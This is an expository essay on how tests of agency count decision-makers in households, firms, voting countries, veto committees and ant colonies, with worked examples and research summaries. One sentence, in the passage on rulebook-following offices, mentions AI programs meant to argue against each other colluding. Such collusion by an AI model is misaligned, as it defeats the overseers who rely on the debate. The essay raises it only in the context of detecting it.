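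For households with two adults, a rejection could mean that the couple is inefficient or that someone else has a say, perhaps a relative who lives elsewhere. Hotz and colleagues suggest that single adults turn to others after a drought or an infestation, while larger households leave decisions to fewer people. Few households had suffered such a shock, and the tests again conflicted. Still, the decision-makers need not all live in the household whose purchases we study.

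### Do older children count?

Dauphin, El Lahga and colleagues (2010), in *Are Children Decision-Makers Within the Household?*, looked for a third decision-maker in 2,745 British families. Each consisted of a married couple and one child aged 16 or over, all with wages of their own. The data cover 1982 to 1993 and 11 kinds of goods, more than the seven needed to test a household of three. Dauphin and colleagues first tested for one decision-maker, moved on to two if they rejected one, and to three if they rejected two. The table gives the probability of a result at least as far from each hypothesis if the hypothesis were true:

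| Families | One decision-maker | Two | Three | Minimum number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Below 0.001 | Below 0.001 | 0.998 | 3 |
| With a daughter | Below 0.001 | 0.049 | 0.999 | 3 |
| With a son | Below 0.001 | 0.504 | Not tested | 2 |
| Child aged 16 to 21 | Below 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.999 | 3 |
| Child aged 22 or over | Below 0.001 | 0.720 | Not tested | 2 |

When the minimum number of decision-makers equals the size of the family, everyone in it must be a decision-maker, including the child. When the minimum is two, the purchases do not show whether those two are the parents or the child and one parent.

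The result for daughters only just passes the 5% threshold, and failing to find a third decision-maker in families with sons does not rule one out, so the tests do not establish that daughters have a say and sons do not. Selection may also affect the results, because children with little influence may already have moved out, as may children with good prospects elsewhere. Dauphin and colleagues note that this bias could go either way.

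They also counted decision-makers using distribution factors, which affect members' bargaining power but not their tastes or total budget. *A test of collective rationality for multi-person households* (2001) had already set out a method for doing this. If there are only two decision-makers, every factor must act through the same balance of power, so all the factors must affect purchases in the same proportions. Dauphin and colleagues used the husband's income, the wife's income relative to his, and the child's income relative to the father's. For example, a higher relative income for the child went with more spending on tobacco and less on recreational goods. This method gave the same minimum as the first for all five samples, though both methods used the same families and the same formula for their spending.

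The probabilities near 1 in the column for three decision-makers are suspiciously high, although they look like strong support. If there were three decision-makers and the test were accurate, a fit as good as the one for all families would occur in only about two of every thousand samples. The test probably overstates the uncertainty in the estimates, so it could miss evidence that these families are inefficient.

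### Counts that are too low

Even in an efficient household, the rank gives only a minimum count. Two people with identical preferences count as one, because moving money between them does not change what the household buys. The colouring rule likewise merged the human and the robot because they shared a goal. Two members also count as one if their weights always move together, because the two weights then look like a single weight.

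Different preferences do not make the matrix asymmetric if the weights never change. The couple in the example had different tastes, but their matrix was symmetric as long as they split the money evenly. It would also be symmetric if one person made every decision, or if the couple permanently agreed to give one partner's wishes 70% of the weight, so purchases alone cannot distinguish these households.

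The coherence test correctly counts a couple with a fixed agreement as one agent if we are counting consistent sets of preferences, because the household has only one. But the count is wrong if we want to know how many people have a say, since both partners do.

### Counts that are too high

The method can also find too many decision-makers if the household is not efficient. Lechene and Preston (2007), in *Demand Properties in Household Nash Equilibrium*, analyse a couple who do not cooperate. Each partner spends their own income as suits them best, taking the other's spending as given. Some of it goes on public goods, such as heating, which both enjoy whoever pays. The couple will usually spend too little on these, because each partner ignores the benefit to the other.

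In an efficient couple, all the asymmetry comes from one balance of power, so R has rank 1. In Lechene and Preston's couple, the partners also affect each other through each public good, so R typically has rank n + 1 when there are n public goods. A couple with one public good would then have an M of rank 4, and the method would count three decision-makers instead of two. Browning, Chiappori and Weiss cite a later version of this analysis and give n as the maximum rank of R, so it would take two public goods to produce the same mistake.

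Two parents who do not cooperate could therefore produce the rank that Dauphin and colleagues attribute to a third decision-maker in the British families. The rank alone does not show which explanation is right, but the effect of the child's income on spending is harder to explain if only the parents decide.

Researchers can also test the non-cooperative model, but only if they know how many goods are public and there are at least five more private goods than public ones, which means at least seven goods in all if one is public. A couple who do not cooperate can still have an R of rank 1, for instance if they pay for separate public goods and neither partner's other choices depend on what the other provides. In that case, the rank of R would not distinguish them from an efficient couple.

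Real couples may fall between the two extremes. In a model by Claude d'Aspremont and Rodolphe Dos Santos Ferreira, each partner can be more or less cooperative. Browning and colleagues report that R can then have any rank from 1 to twice the number of public goods. A larger group that cooperates can therefore produce the same rank as a smaller group that doesn't, so the reliability of the count depends on the assumption of efficiency.

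### The other tests

The household studies do not use the other tests of agency, but the definitions are easy to apply. For the causal adaptation test, suppose a model has a separate purchasing decision and a separate utility for each spouse. If the spouses cooperate efficiently, they take both utilities into account in every purchase, so terminal arrows run from both utilities to both policies, and the colouring rule returns one agent. If they do not cooperate, each policy responds only to that spouse's own utility, and the rule returns two. The rank method, by contrast, counts the spouses correctly only if they cooperate.

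Under the causal abstraction test, a couple with fixed weights is one agent, because a single decision-maker who maximised the same weighted sum would buy the same things at any prices. If the weights change with prices, no utility that depends only on the goods will reproduce the couple's purchases. A utility that also depended on prices could, but it would build the couple's bargaining into the preferences of the supposed single agent.

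In the prediction test, two goals predict a couple's purchases better than one only if prices have shifted the balance between the spouses. A Markov blanket can enclose either spouse or the whole household, but a survey of joint purchases lacks the variables needed to build one for each spouse.

| Test | Where the agent ends | Number of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence test, efficient couple whose weights change | Around each spouse, though purchases do not show who they are | At least two |
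| Coherence test, fixed weights or identical preferences | Around the household | One |
| Coherence test, couple who do not cooperate | Around each spouse | Two, but the rank may suggest more |
| Causal adaptation test | Around the household if the couple is efficient, around each spouse if they do not cooperate | One or two |
| Causal abstraction test | Around the household if the weights are fixed | One, if the household passes |
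| Prediction test | Around each spouse if prices shift the balance between them, otherwise unclear | Two, or no clear answer |
| Markov blanket | Around either spouse or the household | No number |

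## Employees within a firm and voters within a country

A household's purchases show only indirectly who makes its decisions. Firms and governments, however, often record who voted for what, so we can compare a group's decisions with its members' views. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit use this comparison to argue that some groups are agents.

As Jørgensen and colleagues summarise the conditions, a group is an agent if it has states that represent the world, states that motivate it, and a capacity to process both. A firm might meet these conditions with a sales forecast, a profit target and a procedure for the board to set prices using both. The employees need not share the firm's beliefs or aims, so an accountant may doubt the forecast and care only about the salary.

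### A committee that contradicts itself

A group can act on its beliefs only if they are consistent, and consistency is harder for a group than for one person. Suppose a three-person safety committee votes on whether a machine is dangerous and whether a guard would make it safe. The committee should buy the guard only if both are true.

| | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
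| Member 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Member 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority of a group can accept p, accept q and reject "p and q", even when every member is consistent. Legal scholars first noticed this problem in courts with several judges, where a defendant could win or lose depending on whether the judges voted on the verdict or on each issue separately.

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. They assume that each member's judgments are complete (the member accepts every proposition or its negation), consistent (never both) and deductively closed (the member accepts whatever follows from the propositions they accept). They show that no voting rule can guarantee the same three properties for the group if it also meets three conditions. Universal domain means the rule works for every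 possible combination of members' judgments. Anonymity means the result doesn't depend on who holds which judgments. Systematicity means the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on the members' judgments on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

A short proof starts from the table. Anonymity and systematicity imply that the group's judgment on any proposition depends only on how many members accept it. Two members accept p, two accept q and two accept "not both", so the rule must accept all three propositions or reject all three. If it accepts them, the group contradicts itself. If it rejects them, completeness requires the group to accept "p and q", which implies p, but the group has rejected p. For a larger odd number, we can add members in pairs, one who accepts both p and q and one who accepts neither. Each pair adds one supporter to each proposition,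 so all three still have equal support. In an even group, if half accept both p and q and half accept neither, "p and q" has as much support as its negation.

### Three ways out

A group that wants consistent judgments therefore has to give up one of the conditions. It can give up universal domain if its members can be arranged in a single row so that, on every question, the supporters are at one end and the opponents at the other. Majority voting in an odd-sized group then always gives the judgments of the person in the middle. The group can instead give up anonymity by letting one person decide, and List and Pettit note that many corporate bodies implicitly give their directors this kind of authority.

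A group can give up systematicity by voting on some propositions and deducing the others from the results, but this can lead to a judgment that no member holds. In List and Pettit's example, the employees who own a company must decide whether to give up a pay rise to fund protection against electric shocks. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the measure is effective and the loss of pay is bearable.

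| | Serious danger | Effective measure | Bearable loss | Give up the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee 1 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Employee 2 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Employee 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Company | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The company gives up the pay rise, although all three employees think it should not.

### Over and above the members

In *Group agency and supervenience*, List and Pettit argue from such cases that groups can be rational agents over and above their members. In general, a rational group's judgment on one proposition has to depend on its members' judgments on many propositions, not just that one. Suppose all three employees in a second company oppose the sacrifice because they think the danger is trivial. Their answers about the sacrifice are the same as those in the first company, yet the first company gives up the rise and the second keeps it.

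As *The Normative Standing of Group Agents* (2012) describes List and Pettit's position, groups literally have attitudes that we cannot analyse in terms of members' attitudes, but good explanations still appeal to nothing beyond individuals. *How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) objects that the argument for such irreducible attitudes is invalid. A group may believe something that few of its members believe, and its belief about one thing may depend on their attitudes to others, yet the belief may still be reducible and predictable. The example supports the objection, since anyone who knows the voting rule and the employees' answers about the danger, the measure and the loss can deduce the company's decision.

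The philosopher Kirk Ludwig argued in 2007 that even our talk about groups commits us only to their members. "We built a boat" can mean that each of us built one or that we built one together. Ludwig takes the second reading to mean that each of us, and nobody else, was an agent of a single event, the building of a boat, so no further agent called "us" is necessary. Ludwig later extended this approach to organisations, where people's roles give their actions a special standing.

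Treating the group as the only agent can also hide what its members are doing. If employee 3 cares most about keeping the pay rise, they can vote dishonestly that the danger is trivial, which changes the majority on that question, and the company keeps the rise. To explain why the company's judgment about the danger changed, we have to model the three employees rather than a single reasoner.

Ludwig's analysis makes it hard to argue for group agents from ordinary language alone. The formal tests could still count a group as one agent, because they do not require an agent to be irreducible. The actor-critic program also reduces to its two parts, yet the one-agent model correctly predicts what the program does when someone changes the building. We can likewise ask how well a one-agent model predicts the behaviour of a firm or a country.

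### Countries that vote on pollution

Jørgensen and colleagues tried this in a simulation of five countries, with between 99 and 412 citizens each and 1,000 in total. Each country votes on its own level of pollution, x, and X is the total for all five. A citizen's utility is

a × x − b × x² − d × X².

The first term is the benefit of polluting, the second is a cost that grows with the country's own pollution, and the third is the harm from the world total. The numbers a, b and d differ between citizens. The experimenters intervene by lowering citizens' a, as a tax or a campaign might.

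The simpler model replaces the citizens of each country with one agent that has a utility of the same form, with A, B and D in place of a, b and d. If every country plays a best response to the others, its pollution is

x = A/(2B) − (D/B) × X.

For example, if two countries each have an A/B of 4 and a D/B of 0.5, each pollutes 1 unit. If a tax cuts the first country's A/B to 2, its pollution falls to 0.25. The second country's pollution rises to 1.25 because extra pollution does less harm when the world total is lower.

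To connect the two models, Jørgensen and colleagues first estimated D/B for each country from ten interventions that left its own citizens unchanged. For the random dictator rule described below, where chance would have biased this estimate, they used an average over the citizens instead. They then trained a neural network on 1,000 sets of interventions to estimate A/B for each country from the changes in citizens' preferences, and tested it on 500 new sets.

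They compared it with a baseline that always predicts the pollution levels from before any intervention, or the average of those levels where the outcome depends on chance. The errors below are mean absolute errors, summed over the five countries.

| Voting rule | Level it chooses | Error with countries as agents | Baseline error | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | The one with the highest total utility for citizens | 0.062 | 1.254 | −95.0% |
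| Median voting | The median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | −88.6% |
| Random dictator | The one that suits a citizen picked at random | 5.077 | 4.645 | +9.3% |

Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, citizens report their preferences, and payments make truthful reporting their best strategy. The mechanism maximises the sum of their utilities, which has the same form as the country's utility, so Jørgensen and colleagues knew in advance that the one-agent model of each country was exact. The 95.0% therefore measures how well the network learned a translation that was certain to exist. Median voting does not guarantee an exact translation, so its result is more informative.

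Under the random dictator result, someone is still in charge, because once a citizen is drawn, the country pursues exactly what that citizen wants. But the next draw may select someone with very different preferences, and a model based only on the citizens' preferences cannot predict who will be drawn.

Even the result for median voting is weak evidence that the countries are agents. The baseline is easy to beat because it ignores the interventions, and Jørgensen and colleagues did not compare their model with one that predicts pollution without assuming any goals. Their model is also very flexible. For any five pollution levels, some set of values for A/B produces them exactly, namely

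A/B = 2 × (x + (D/B) × X).

In the two-country example, values of 9 and 3 produce pollution levels of 3 and 0. The network can use the preferences of all 1,000 citizens to set each country's value, so it could learn to imitate almost any voting rule with a predictable outcome, even one under which countries don't respond to each other as agents would. A stricter test would let each country's value depend only on its own citizens. The model would then have to predict how a country reacts when only its neighbours' preferences change. Jørgensen and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept, and it shows how one could estimate a country's goals from its citizens' preferences.

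### Offices that follow a rulebook

Citizens in the simulation change how they vote when circumstances change. If every clerk in an office instead follows a fixed rulebook, whatever the results, then the office as a whole does not adapt either, so it is not a non-trivial agent. This follows from Jørgensen and colleagues' proposition about parts that never adapt.

The proof compares any two situations that the one-agent model can represent. In a strong abstraction, each situation corresponds to some change in the detailed model. The clerks follow the same rules after either change, so the office as a whole responds to any given input in the same way. If the one-agent model keeps different inputs distinct, its single decision-maker must also follow the same policy in both situations, though it may approve one application and refuse another.

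Whether a candidate agent passes the test depends on which parts it includes. If a manager rewrites the rulebook whenever complaints rise, the clerks alone fail, but the clerks and the manager together may pass. An industry can also adapt when none of its firms does. Suppose some workshops always burn coal, others always burn gas, and any that lose money close. If coal becomes expensive, the industry moves to gas even though no workshop changes fuel. The model still contains a mechanism that adapts, because fuel prices affect which workshops stay open.

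The converse also fails, because the two players stuck on the worse outcome in Hi-Lo adapt to each other but do not form one agent under best response. Jørgensen and colleagues hope that results like theirs could help rule out collusion between AI programs that are meant to argue against each other. The proposition would cover such programs only if their policies were fixed, which excludes programs that learn from each other's arguments.

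### One firm or a thousand

The coherence test has a different problem with firms, because it finds a single agent too easily. A standard textbook result in economics is that units which each maximise profit at fixed prices together behave like one profit-maximiser. Suppose two workshops make the same kind of chair. Making k chairs costs k²/4 pounds in workshop A and k²/2 pounds in workshop B. Each keeps making chairs until the next one would cost more than it sells for. At a price of £12, this gives:

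| | Chairs | Revenue | Cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop A | 24 | £288 | £144 | £144 |
| Workshop B | 12 | £144 | £72 | £72 |
| Both | 36 | £432 | £216 | £216 |

A single owner of both workshops would have A make two chairs for every one that B makes, since that is the cheapest way to divide the work. Making k chairs in total then costs k²/6 pounds, and at £12 the most profitable number is again 36, for the same profit of £216. The two cases match at every price. Neither workshop's output affects the other's profit, so

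max(profit A + profit B) = max(profit A) + max(profit B).

An observer who sees only the total purchases and sales of a thousand workshops cannot tell whether they belong to one profit-maximiser or a thousand. A group of rival firms therefore passes the test for a single profit-maximiser as readily as the divisions of one firm. The rank method for households does not help, because it detects money moving between people with different tastes, and profit-maximisers have no fixed budget to divide. It would return a minimum of one however many workshops there were.

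The result fails if the units are large enough to affect prices. Suppose two separately owned springs supply all the bottled water in a town, bottling costs nothing, and the price in pounds is 30 minus the number of crates sold. If each owner plays a best response to the other, each sells 10 crates at £10 and earns £100. A single profit-maximiser who owned both springs would sell only 15 crates in total, at £15, and earn £225, so the two rivals do not behave like one profit-maximiser.

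They can still pass the coherence test because it allows any goal. An agent that gave equal weight to its own revenue and to the total value of the water to customers would sell 20 crates, as the rivals do. It would also match them if customers became willing to pay more or less for every crate. Passing the test therefore does not show that the units are cooperating.

### Committees with vetoes

Groups that require unanimous agreement can be harder to describe with a single utility function. Wentworth (2019) argued in *Why Subagents?* that a committee whose members all have vetoes may have incomplete preferences. It keeps what it has when its members disagree about a change. In a later version of the example, two people, David and John, share a pizza and accept a different topping only if both prefer it.

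| Utility for | Sausage | Anchovy | Pepperoni | Mushroom | Cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| John | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

David and John will not swap mushroom and anchovy in either direction, nor anchovy and pepperoni. If we treated these refusals as indifference, all three toppings would have the same utility. But both people prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so no single utility function fits their choices. Nobody can exploit the pair through a cycle of trades, because every swap they accept makes both of them better off.

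Whether they pass the coherence test therefore depends on whether consistent preferences must rank every pair of options. If some pairs can be left unranked, the test can also give a minimum number of members. Wentworth showed that a committee with vetoes can reproduce any preferences that contain no cycles, and that the smallest such committee has as many members as the order dimension of the preferences. The order dimension is the smallest number of rankings that all favor a change exactly when the group accepts it. For the pizzas, it is two.

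Like the rank method, this gives only a minimum. If a thousand committee members each shared David's or John's tastes, the committee's preferences would still have an order dimension of two. The number of options also limits the count. Toshio Hiraguchi proved in 1951 that the order dimension of four or more options is at most half their number, so choices among five toppings cannot reveal more than two members. Detecting a thousand directors this way would require at least two thousand options.

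Wentworth later changed position. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), written with David Lorell, Wentworth credits Nate Soares, another AI researcher, with the argument that such a committee has a reason to complete its preferences. David and John could sign a contract under which John stops vetoing changes from mushroom to anchovy and David stops vetoing changes from anchovy to pepperoni.

| Change | Effect on David | Effect on John |
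|---|---|---|
| Mushroom to anchovy | +2 | −1 |
| Anchovy to pepperoni | −1 | +2 |
| Both, equally often | +1 | +1 |

Each gives up something, but if the two changes happen equally often, together they replace mushroom with pepperoni, which both prefer. If the second change happened three times as often as the first, David would lose by the contract. They can correct this by choosing at random, with suitable odds, which vetoes to give up. If they give up both vetoes, the pair ranks the toppings in a single order, with sausage first, then pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese. The general argument is that members keep finding such bargains until the group has a single utility function.

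The count would then fall from two to one, although David and John still have different tastes. But the argument works only if they agree on how likely the various offers are and can reach and keep a bargain. Wentworth and Lorell also note that, oddly, the members in the basic version plan ahead when they sign the contract but ignore the future when they accept or refuse each offer. They suggest that the members could instead value each topping partly for what they might later trade it for, though the contract might then have to change over time.

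### Coalitions and agents at two levels

*Partial Utilitarianism* (Danan, 2022) states a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi that applies when members do merge into a single maximiser of expected utility. If each member also maximises expected utility, and the group follows any preference its members share, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of theirs. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves countries are an example with equal weights.

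The AI researcher Richard Ngo doubts that this is the right model of agents in general. He had argued that as AI systems became more intelligent, their goals would become more systematic until they converged on one simple goal. *Coalitional agency* considers that this might not happen because agents usually benefit from protecting the goals they already have. In Ngo's account, an agent is a group of cooperating subagents, each of which may itself be a coalition.

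A coalition need not maximise expected utility. Suppose a firm can build a new office near its northern division or its southern one, and each division wants the office equally. If the firm maximises the equally weighted sum of the divisions' utilities, it is indifferent between north, south and a coin toss. But the divisions might insist on the coin toss because it gives both a fair chance. An expected utility maximiser cannot prefer the toss to both sites, because the toss's expected utility is the average of theirs. A coherence test that requires expected utility maximisation would therefore reject this firm even if its divisions cooperate perfectly.

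One objection is that coalitions are unstable, because their members could draw lots for a leader and then pursue only the leader's goals. But members may prefer a compromise to drawing lots. If the winner gets 10 and the loser gets 0, each of two members expects 5 on average before the draw, so both would prefer a compromise worth 7 to each. The coalitional account still lacks a mathematical rule for which subagents form a coalition, so it cannot yet be used to count agents.

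Kulveit thinks that a theory of agents made of other agents is a critical missing piece in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Kulveit wants the theory to represent goals, to be expressive enough for real situations, and to use the same kind of mathematical object at every level. A model in which agents vote to produce a contract would fail the last requirement, because a contract is not an agent.

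The work on voting meets part of this demand. In List and Pettit's theorem, the members and the group both have sets of judgments, but neither has desires or takes actions. The simulation comes closer, because its citizens and countries both have utilities and respond to others. But the model with countries as agents no longer contains the citizens, so it cannot describe a goal that one level has for the other, such as a firm's aim of making its employees more loyal. Kulveit wants the theory to express such goals, among other things. Hallgren (2025) similarly complains in *Open Questions In Collective Agency* that no foundational theory predicts when a collection of parts will become an agent or how robust that agent will be.

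### N, one or N + 1

For a firm with N employees, Kulveit's theory would ideally be able to yield N + 1 agents, the employees plus the firm itself. List and Pettit's conditions already give this count if the firm meets them, since the employees remain agents too. Ludwig's analysis counts only the N employees.

Kenton and colleagues do not apply the causal adaptation test to firms, but if they did, the result would depend on how the firm pays people. If each of N salespeople cares only about a commission on their own sales, each has a separate utility and the colouring rule returns N agents. If they all care only about a share of the same profit, the rule merges them into one agent, as it did with the human and the robot. It never returns N + 1 agents, the salespeople plus the firm, because each decision gets only one colour. The causal abstraction test has a similar limit, since each variable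 in the detailed model can belong to only one variable in the simpler one. The simulation contains 1,000 agents at one level and five at the other, but no single model contains all 1,005.

The prediction test could count N + 1 agents, the N employees and the firm itself, if goals at both levels improve the predictions. When a cashier leaves a shop, someone else usually arrives to do nearly the same work. The shop's goal of serving customers predicts this better than the old cashier's goals do, but the cashier's own goals better predict when the cashier will take a holiday or resign. A model with both kinds of goal would score better if its improved predictions saved more bits than it takes to state the extra goal. None of the work described here has made this comparison for a real firm.

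A Markov blanket can enclose one employee or a firm's whole staff. But employees also belong to households, so a blanket around the staff includes some members of many families and leaves out others.

| Test | Where the agent ends | Number of agents |
|---|---|---|
| List and Pettit's conditions | Around each employee and around the firm | N + 1 if the firm meets them |
| Causal adaptation test | Around each employee if each has a separate goal, around the firm if all share one | N or one |
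| Causal abstraction test | Around each country under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism | One per country, or all the citizens in the detailed model |
| Coherence test, units that take prices as given | Around any unit or any group of units | No number, since one firm and a thousand look the same |
| Coherence test, committee with vetoes | Around the committee, if preferences may be incomplete | One committee with at least as many members as the order dimension |
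| Prediction test | Around the employees, the firm or both, depending on which goals improve predictions | N, one or N + 1 |
| Markov blanket | Around any employee or the whole firm | No number |

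## Ants within a colony

A worker ant belongs to one colony, unlike an employee, who has a life outside the firm. In many species workers never reproduce. They help a few nestmates do so, much as a muscle cell helps the cells that become eggs or sperm. The computer scientist James Marshall told Inside Science that all the insects in a nest form one organism, whose members share the group's interests. O'Shea-Wheller, who simulated two kinds of predator attack on ant colonies, also regards the colony as a single organism. PBS's *How ants respond to predators suggests superorganism capabilities* reports that workers picked up the larvae and the whole colony moved to another nest about a foot away. Takao Sasaki, who also studies ants, doubted that such coordination was special to colonies like these.

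The information test picks out anything whose past carries information about its future, so an ant and its colony can both pass.

### Predicting the next state

In *The Information Theory of Individuality* (2014), Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues wanted a way to find individuals without assuming that they have membranes or reproduce. Ideally, visitors to another planet could use it while knowing little about what life there looks like. They would measure many things over time, divide the measurements into a system and its environment, and check how well the system's present state predicts its next one.

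The unit of measurement is the bit, which is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. The mutual information I(X; Y) is the number of bits by which knowing Y reduces our uncertainty about X. Let S and E be the present states of the system and the environment, and S′ the system's next state. The chain rule of information theory splits what S and E together tell us about S′ in two ways, where the bar means "once we know":

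I(S′; S, E) = I(S′; S) + I(S′; E | S)

I(S′; S, E) = I(S′; E) + I(S′; S | E)

Some information may be present in both the system and the environment. The upper line credits it to the system, and the lower line credits it to the environment. In the journal version, also called *The information theory of individuality* (2020), Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues derive three forms of individuality from these terms:

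| Form | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Organismal | I(S′; S) | How well the system predicts itself |
| Colonial | I(S′; S \| E) | What the system adds once we know the environment |
| Environment-driven | I(S′; E \| S) | What the environment adds once we know the system |

The paper's main example of the colonial form, despite the name, is microbes that regulate themselves through constant exchange with their surroundings. An example of the environment-driven form is a vortex formed by temperature differences in a fluid.

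A system can have a fairly high organismal score and a colonial score of zero. Suppose there is a puddle on a given day if and only if it rained the day before, rainy and dry days are equally common, and nine days in ten have the same weather as the day before. Knowing whether there is a puddle today gives 0.53 bits of information about whether there will be one tomorrow, so the puddle's organismal score is fairly high. But today's weather fully determines whether there will be a puddle tomorrow, so today's puddle adds no information and the colonial score is zero. Krakauer and colleagues interpret information shared with the environment as a sign of adaptation or learning, but the puddle shares information with the weather only because rain produces it.

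They allow individuality to come in degrees and individuals to contain other individuals, as cells contain organelles and colonies contain ants. Integrated information theory, by contrast, has an exclusion rule that forbids nesting.

### Two bits, two or three individuals

A world of two bits, A and B, shows how the choice of measure affects the count. Independent tosses of a fair coin set their starting values. B never changes. A stays the same if B is 0 and flips if B is 1, so A's next value is A XOR B, which is 1 when exactly one of the two bits is 1.

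If we know only that A is now 1, its next value is equally likely to be 0 or 1, because B is. A's past therefore tells us nothing about its future. Once we know B, however, A's present value determines its next one, which is worth a full bit. B always predicts itself, and the pair predicts both of its next bits:

| Candidate | Organismal | Colonial | Environment-driven |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
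| B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A and B together | 2 | 2 | 0 |

If every system with a score above zero counts as an individual, the organismal measure gives two individuals, B and the pair, and the colonial measure gives three. The pair has the same score on both measures because it has no environment.

Krakauer and colleagues also mention XOR, as the standard case in which the colonial measure exceeds the organismal one. It is the extreme case of a simulation in their journal version. A system s and an environment e each take the value +1 or −1, and the chance that the system is next at +1 is

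1 / (1 + e^(−2x)), where x = δ + αs + βe + γse

and the e raised to a power is the usual mathematical constant. The number α sets how strongly the system depends on its own past, β how strongly it follows the environment, and γ how much it depends on the two in combination. If γ is 5 and the others are zero, the next state equals s × e with probability 0.99995, which is XOR in another notation. As γ increased in the simulation, organismal individuality survived only where α was high, and colonial individuality became clearest where α and β were low.

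The 2014 version proposes a different measure for colonies, the organismal score minus the colonial one, which is supposed to be high when a system and its environment combine in complex ways. But the XOR example in that version contradicts this, since A would score 0 − 1 = −1. The journal version's use of the colonial measure is more consistent.

The count also depends on how often we look. A flips at every step if B is 1 and never changes if B is 0, so after two steps it is always back at its starting value. Over two steps, A therefore predicts itself perfectly, and the organismal measure also gives three individuals. Krakauer and colleagues warn that the choice of timescale is critical, and hope that searching for individuals will itself reveal which timescale to use.

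### Where to stop adding parts

Neither measure shows where an individual ends, because, as Krakauer and colleagues prove, the scores never fall when we add variables to the system. In the 2014 version, they suggest extending the system until adding more no longer improves prediction. For example, an animal's metabolism helps us predict its behaviour, but a second animal's limbs probably don't.

The formulas measure how well the enlarged system predicts its own future, not how well it predicts the original animal's future. Two coins lying untouched on different tables each hold one bit of information about which side will be up later, so together they hold two. Adding the second animal's limbs could raise the score in the same way, even if the two animals never met.

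The journal version concludes that finding precise boundaries would require a penalty on size, but does not specify one. A fixed penalty for each variable would not be enough. At half a bit per variable, B has an organismal score of 0.5 and the pair scores higher, at 1. But the two unrelated coins also score 0.5 each and 1 together, so this penalty would favor grouping them too.

There are also far too many candidate groups to count every one that passes. *A coarse-graining account of individuality* notes that n variables can be divided into a system and an environment in 2ⁿ − 2 ways. A colony of 100 ants with one variable each can be divided in more than 10³⁰ ways. If each ant's past helps at all to predict its future, every one of these groups has an organismal score above zero, including a random half of the colony.

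*Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* gives a stricter condition. A set of species is an individual if it predicts its own future better than any of its parts does, and if adding anything makes the prediction worse. If prediction is measured in raw bits, additions never lower the score, so only the complete system could pass. The score could instead be the share of its own future that a system predicts. In the two-bit world, A then scores 0%, while B and the pair both score 100%. The pair fails because it scores no higher than B, and B fails because adding A doesn't lower the score, so the count falls to zero.

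B also shows that an individual in this sense doesn't need goals, since B only stays the same. Krakauer and colleagues think a full account should include a way for the individual to correct errors, which would help to distinguish living things from other things that last. Even with that addition, we would need to know what ants and colonies choose before calling either an agent.

### A decoy nest

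Experiments on ants have applied the coherence test to both individual ants and whole colonies. A chooser with one consistent ranking should not change its preference between two options because a worse third option appears. Yet honeybees and hummingbirds that like two nectar sources equally can start to prefer one when they encounter a third that is worse than both, and people make similar mistakes.

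In 2009, Stephen Pratt and Susan Edwards reported an experiment with *Temnothorax curvispinosus*, an acorn ant whose colonies of 50 to 200 can live inside a nutshell. When a nest is badly damaged, scouts search for a new one, and once enough of them gather at a site, they carry the other ants there. Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals* describes the experiment, in which 26 colonies chose between two artificial nests. One was dark inside, which suggests thick walls, but had a wide entrance that is hard to defend. The other had a narrow entrance but was bright inside. The colonies split about evenly.

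Pratt and Edwards then added decoys, such as a nest similar to the bright one but even brighter. The decoys had no effect. If the colonies compared nests as bees compare flowers, the brighter decoy should have made the original bright nest more attractive.

A test of only 26 colonies could miss a small effect. If each colony had an even chance of choosing either nest, the number choosing the bright one would typically vary by two or three from one trial to the next. The result also describes the colonies as a group, so it can't show whether each colony had a settled preference or just avoided the decoy and chose at random between the other two nests.

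Sasaki and Pratt (2011), in *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals*, provide stronger evidence by giving isolated *Temnothorax* ants and intact colonies the same difficult choice between two nests. Experience of an unattractive decoy changed which nest the isolated ants preferred, but the colonies kept the same preference. Since the decoy strongly affected single ants, the colonies' consistency is unlikely to mean that it was too weak.

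Colonies have also done better than single ants on other tests of rationality. Sasaki, Pratt and Kacelnik (2018), in *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals*, note that colonies suffer less from choice overload, in which decisions get worse as the number of options grows. *Rational time investment during collective decision making in Temnothorax ants* examines decision speed. A choice between two similar nests deserves less time, because choosing the worse one does little harm. According to *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants*, colonies decide faster when the nests are similar, while single ants take longer.

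### When colonies are less consistent

A colony does not always choose well. National Geographic's *Madness of crowds* reports another experiment by Sasaki and Pratt, in which colonies were better than single ants at choosing between closely matched nests but worse when the difference was obvious. Ants recruit others to the site they have found, so a few early visitors to a poor nest can draw in many more before recruitment to the better nest catches up.

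Nicolis, Zabzina and colleagues (2011) modeled this kind of recruitment mathematically in *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback*. If recruitment is too weak, the group fails to agree, and if it is too strong, chance events early on can decide the outcome. The best strength depends on the number of options. A colony whose recruitment works well for two nests may therefore change its preference when more are available, even though the nests themselves are the same. On this account, colonies choose consistently only in some situations, which may include the one the decoy experiments tested.

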